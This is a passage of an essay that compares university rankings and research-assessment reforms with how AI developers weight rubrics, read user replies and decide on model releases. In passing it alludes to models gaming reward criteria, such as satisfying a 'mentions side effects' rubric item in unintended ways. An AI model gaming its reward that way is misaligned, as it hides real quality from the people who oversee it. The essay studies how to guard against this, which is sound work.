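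Withdrawal can do much more harm when a ranking depends on the missing data. *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings* (Wooten, 2026) reports that several leading high schools in western New York fell thousands of places in another *U.S. News* ranking in September 2026 because the state had not allowed the use of its Advanced Placement exam data.

Chatbot users could mount a similar boycott by opting out of training, but they would still get a model trained on everyone else's replies and would have no influence on it. It is unclear whether a large enough group could force a developer to change a reward, as the law schools did. Those schools were famous and had press attention.

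The equivalent of the new formula is a rubric with new weights. In medicine, the evidence for this remedy is poor, since new weights did nothing to restore appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. As with the law schools, scores from before and after the change are also no longer comparable, so a developer needs to keep grading some answers with the old weights.

### Doing without a total

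A ranking can also publish its measures separately instead of adding them up. In Germany, the CHE university ranking has done this since 1998, placing departments in a top, middle or bottom group on each measure. U-Multirank, which started in 2014 with European Union funding, graded universities from A to E on about 30 measures and let readers choose the ones they cared about.

These projects show that a ranking doesn't need a total score, but they don't show that universities behave better when ranked this way. Anyone can still rebuild a total by counting the A grades. Collecting 30 measures is also a burden, which the League of European Research Universities cited when it refused to support U-Multirank in 2013. U-Multirank never replaced the league tables that give every university a single position.

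The AI counterpart is a list of separate scores with a limit on each. Sun and colleagues did not test this idea in their experiment with secrets. Training still needs a rule for trading one quality against another at every update.

Choosing which version to release is different, because a developer does it only a few times. If five versions are left at the end of training, people can compare all their scores, read some of the answers and argue about them. Combining each version's scores into a total would save them very little time.

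### Reading and discretion

Research assessment has a similar problem. Committees often judge scientists by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent articles. In 2013, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) called on committees to stop using it in hiring, promotion and funding decisions, and to consider the research itself. In the interview with Ossandón and colleagues, lists of approved journals are similarly said to create the illusion that one can know how good a piece of work is without reading it.

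More than 20,000 people and organizations have signed DORA, but a signature doesn't show that a committee has changed its habits. In 2019, Erin McKiernan and colleagues reported that 40% of the research-intensive universities they studied in the United States and Canada mentioned the impact factor in their promotion and tenure rules, mostly with approval. Utrecht University went further than signing, announcing in 2021 that it would stop using the impact factor in hiring and promotion. About 170 Dutch academics objected in an open letter that the new approach would make decisions more arbitrary.

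A developer can do the equivalent by reading a sample of people's original replies after training, not only their scores or a model's summary of them. If a problem affects 1% of replies, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The developer should also take extra samples from each score, since the sample would otherwise contain mostly complaints and few thanks. A reader who can see both the reply and the task could catch misplaced thanks like those of Kongsilp's simulated customers. To learn about users who don't reply, the developer would have to ask some of them what happened.

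Reading 300 replies at two minutes each takes ten hours. It can also invade people's privacy, because they may have written about an illness or a death without expecting a stranger to read it. The developer needs their consent and should remove names before anyone reads the replies.

Espeland points to hiring and tenure as decisions in which universities still allow this kind of attention. When an American department considers someone for tenure, colleagues read the articles, argue about them and ask outside experts for letters. Citation counts may be part of the file, but a colleague can still make the case for a brilliant paper in an obscure journal. Sauder calls these decisions islands of qualitative evaluation. He wonders what happens to such a judgment when it is passed up the university hierarchy, since departments often find numbers to support a decision they reached on other grounds.

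The decision to release a model is the closest thing in AI to a tenure review. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, and the company later promised to let such doubts block a release, which gives the testers' judgment more force. The drawback is that releases may be delayed, sometimes over concerns that turn out to be mistaken.

Espeland also agrees with a suggestion to limit the distance from which people may judge. A dean who has never read a department's research has to rely on numbers, whereas the head of the department may not need to. In AI training, this would mean that the people who write the criteria also read the answers and replies, and have the authority to change the rubric. The pharmacist who wrote "mentions side effects" would see what the model now does to satisfy that criterion. No experiment described here compares this arrangement with a more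 distant one. Espeland expects the main obstacle to be people at the top, who rarely give up decisions voluntarily, and she warns that passing decisions down has hazards too.

Bias is one of those hazards. Espeland describes committee members who like a candidate first and find arguments for their choice afterwards. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold examined reviewers' scores for applicants to Sweden's Medical Research Council. A woman had to be about two and a half times as productive as the average man to get the same competence rating, and applicants with ties to a committee member also did better. A follow-up a decade later found that women were no longer at a disadvantage, but that ties to the committee still helped.

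Fair-minded people can also be inconsistent. In 2014, the organizers of the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A developer who replaced a model judge's scores with one reader's impressions might lose just as much information.

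Readers can write down their opinions before discussing them, so that a confident colleague doesn't decide for everyone. The developer can give 50 of the 300 replies to a second reader and show another 20 to the same reader twice. If readers contradict each other, or themselves, on a third of the replies, the developer shouldn't change the rubric based on their conclusions until more people have read them. The developer can also rewrite a complaint in another dialect without changing its meaning and see whether readers take it less seriously.
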